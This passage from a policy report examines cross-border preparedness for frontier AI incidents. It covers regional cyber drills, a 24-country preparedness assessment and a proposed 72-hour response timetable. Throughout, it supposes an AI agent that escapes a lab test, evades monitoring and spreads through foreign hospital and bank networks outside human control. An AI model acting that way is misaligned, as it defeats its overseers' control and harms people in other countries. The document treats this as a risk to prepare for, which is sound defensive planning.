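Singapore has hosted a similar drill for the ASEAN countries since 2006. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore describes an edition in which 19 teams faced malware and phishing messages made with AI. The agency (2025) says the October 2025 edition brought together 36 responders from ten ASEAN members, five partners and Timor-Leste. Bernama's *ASEAN, Partners Conduct Regional Drill To Bolster Defences Against Cyber Attacks* reports that they also practised coordinating their response to an incident that hit critical systems in several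 countries at once. Teams could hardly do that without telling each other what they saw, so the drill may be the best existing rehearsal for the technical side of a warning, although the main theme of the October edition was the security of network devices.

In June 2024, the US cyber agency, CISA, held its first exercise on AI incidents. SecurityWeek reports that one aim was to assess how government agencies, companies and international participants could share information. CISA planned to write the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise.

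The G7 also plans to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks. Japan's finance minister announced the plans in October after a meeting in Bangkok, but officials had set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026) reports that the scenario will be AI-driven cyberattacks on the financial system. The official communiqué, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, was vaguer, stating that ministers discussed how frontier models affect cyber risks in finance and how to strengthen their collective preparedness. The G7 could add a lab accident to the scenario with little extra work, because a bank under attack from an AI agent needs the same early facts whether the agent belongs to a criminal or has escaped from a test.

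Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also run exercises, but for a political and public revolt after a catastrophic AI event, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which cites Axios. The event they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that knocks out a service such as banking or the internet. Companies that have practised for a revolt may still have no plan for telling another country's response team, such as Brazil's, which addresses to block.

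Foreign ministries, which might have to send or receive a warning, organised none of these exercises. Some practice may have gone unreported, since many drills are private. For example, the October 2026 ASEAN drill was invitation-only, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *ASEAN CERT Incident Drill (ACID)* (2026).

### How 24 countries score on paper

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, covers preparedness more broadly. The conference's researchers searched public documents from 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and France, for evidence on 22 indicators. They placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. They describe countries in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements".

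| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers | Do those tiers require an exercise? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI risks | About two-thirds | No |
| Emergency response and recovery | About 40% | No |
| Warning other countries and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% | Yes, a multinational one |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter | No |

For emergency response, the researchers looked for six things: an emergency plan that covers AI, arrangements between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, a response to a real AI incident, a review afterwards, and records of recovery. The top tier requires a plan, a real incident that officials handled, a review, and either coordination between agencies or records of recovery. A country can therefore reach the top tier without ever holding an exercise, but it cannot do so without having had a real incident, however often it has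 rehearsed.

The cross-border indicator has stricter requirements for practice. To reach the top two tiers, a country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and must also have either agreed to share information on AI risks or issued a security notice jointly with a foreign institution. At most seven of the 24 countries had done so. Even those countries may not have practised for a lab accident, because the researchers list APCERT's reports among their sources, and the 2025 ransomware drill would probably count as an exercise. None of the criteria covers whether a country has a duty to warn others.

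The researchers searched public documents. They say that a failure to find evidence does not mean a country lacks an arrangement, and governments differ in how much they publish. They also counted only rules that specifically address AI or mention it, so France and Germany get no credit for the EU cybersecurity law that makes them warn other members of significant incidents, even though it would apply to an escaped agent. The search ended on 31 August 2026, so it missed the US-China agreement on an incident channel.

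Scores can also be too high, because a published plan may name an office that nobody staffs at night. Another concern is independence, since most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions and China is one of the countries assessed, although one of the programme's three leaders was a Cambridge researcher. The detailed criteria help by letting others repeat the search. The scores are most useful as a list of questions to ask a government, and the researchers avoid ranking countries or giving them overall scores.

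### The first 72 hours

An exercise needs a timetable to test. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, an August 2026 post by a writer called Xiyue, proposes one and invites criticism of it. The timetable has four overlapping periods, each with a different main task.

| Hours | Main task | What a foreign government would need | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | The lab saves its logs, records which model was involved and pauses access if it can | Addresses the model reached, and whether the lab can stop it | The lab |
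| 6–24 | An independent evaluator checks the lab's first account | Which software is vulnerable, and whether the attack works outside the lab | The lab and the evaluator |
| 24–48 | Experts assess the danger, and officials decide what to do | A warning, with a clear account of what is still uncertain | The host government |
| 48–72 | Officials inform the public and limit who sees dangerous details | Technical details that the public statement leaves out | The host government and those it chooses to tell |

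The proposal has investigators record what the model did before they try to explain it, because a lab has strong reasons to settle quickly on a convenient story. They then list competing explanations and say how confident they are in each. Any disagreement among the investigators stays in the report as it moves up to officials. This would also help foreign governments, because a warning that passes through a lab, a regulator and two foreign ministries could easily lose its caveats and sound far more certain than the engineers were.

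The timing is less suitable for other countries. The proposal lists contacting foreign counterparts as an option for officials on the second day, which could be too late if an agent is already moving through hospital networks abroad. The lab could send a list of addresses and times through its government within the first six hours and leave the explanation for later. This need not conflict with the proposal's caution about explanations, because the list only records what the lab observed.

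During the first day, investigators would ask whether the model produced a new, working attack, whether it evaded monitoring, and whether an outside user received information they could act on. They should also ask whether the model affected anything in another country. Otherwise, the officials deciding on warnings the second day may not know whom to warn.

OpenAI's experience in July shows the limits of any such timetable. The company told Hugging Face and the public within 72 hours of its alert on 19 July, but did not disclose the four accounts at other services until 28 July. An exercise that starts when the lab notices a problem would also leave out the eight days between the start of the break-in and that alert. Organisers should therefore sometimes start with a foreign victim who has found an intruder and does not know whose it is.

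### What an exercise can and cannot show

Exercises are a good way to find missing contacts and unclear authority. For example, a duty officer in Nairobi could call the number listed for Washington at 3 a.m. to check whether anyone answers, and whether that person can confirm receipt without a minister's approval. The World Health Organization already runs exercises of this kind for epidemics. In April 2026 its Polaris II simulation tested how information and staff would move between countries, according to the World Internet Conference's researchers.

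A tabletop exercise cannot show whether containment would work. When players order a data centre isolated, the organisers have to decide whether that stops the AI, and they have little to base the decision on. Gruetzemacher notes that very little research addresses what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. Engineers can test some measures in practice, for example by disconnecting a hospital from the internet for an hour or restoring a payment system from its backups. Those tests would show whether people can carry out the measures, but not how a capable AI system would react to them.

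Players in a game can also admit to an accident without losing trade or facing an angry parliament, so a government that sends its warning promptly in an exercise might still hesitate in a real accident. Organisers can recreate some of the pressure, as the European games did by making the government a backer of the company at fault. They could go further by having separate teams play the host state and the affected state in different rooms. The host team would lose points for every warning it sent, so the affected team would have to decide what to do with late and incomplete information, as a real government probably would.
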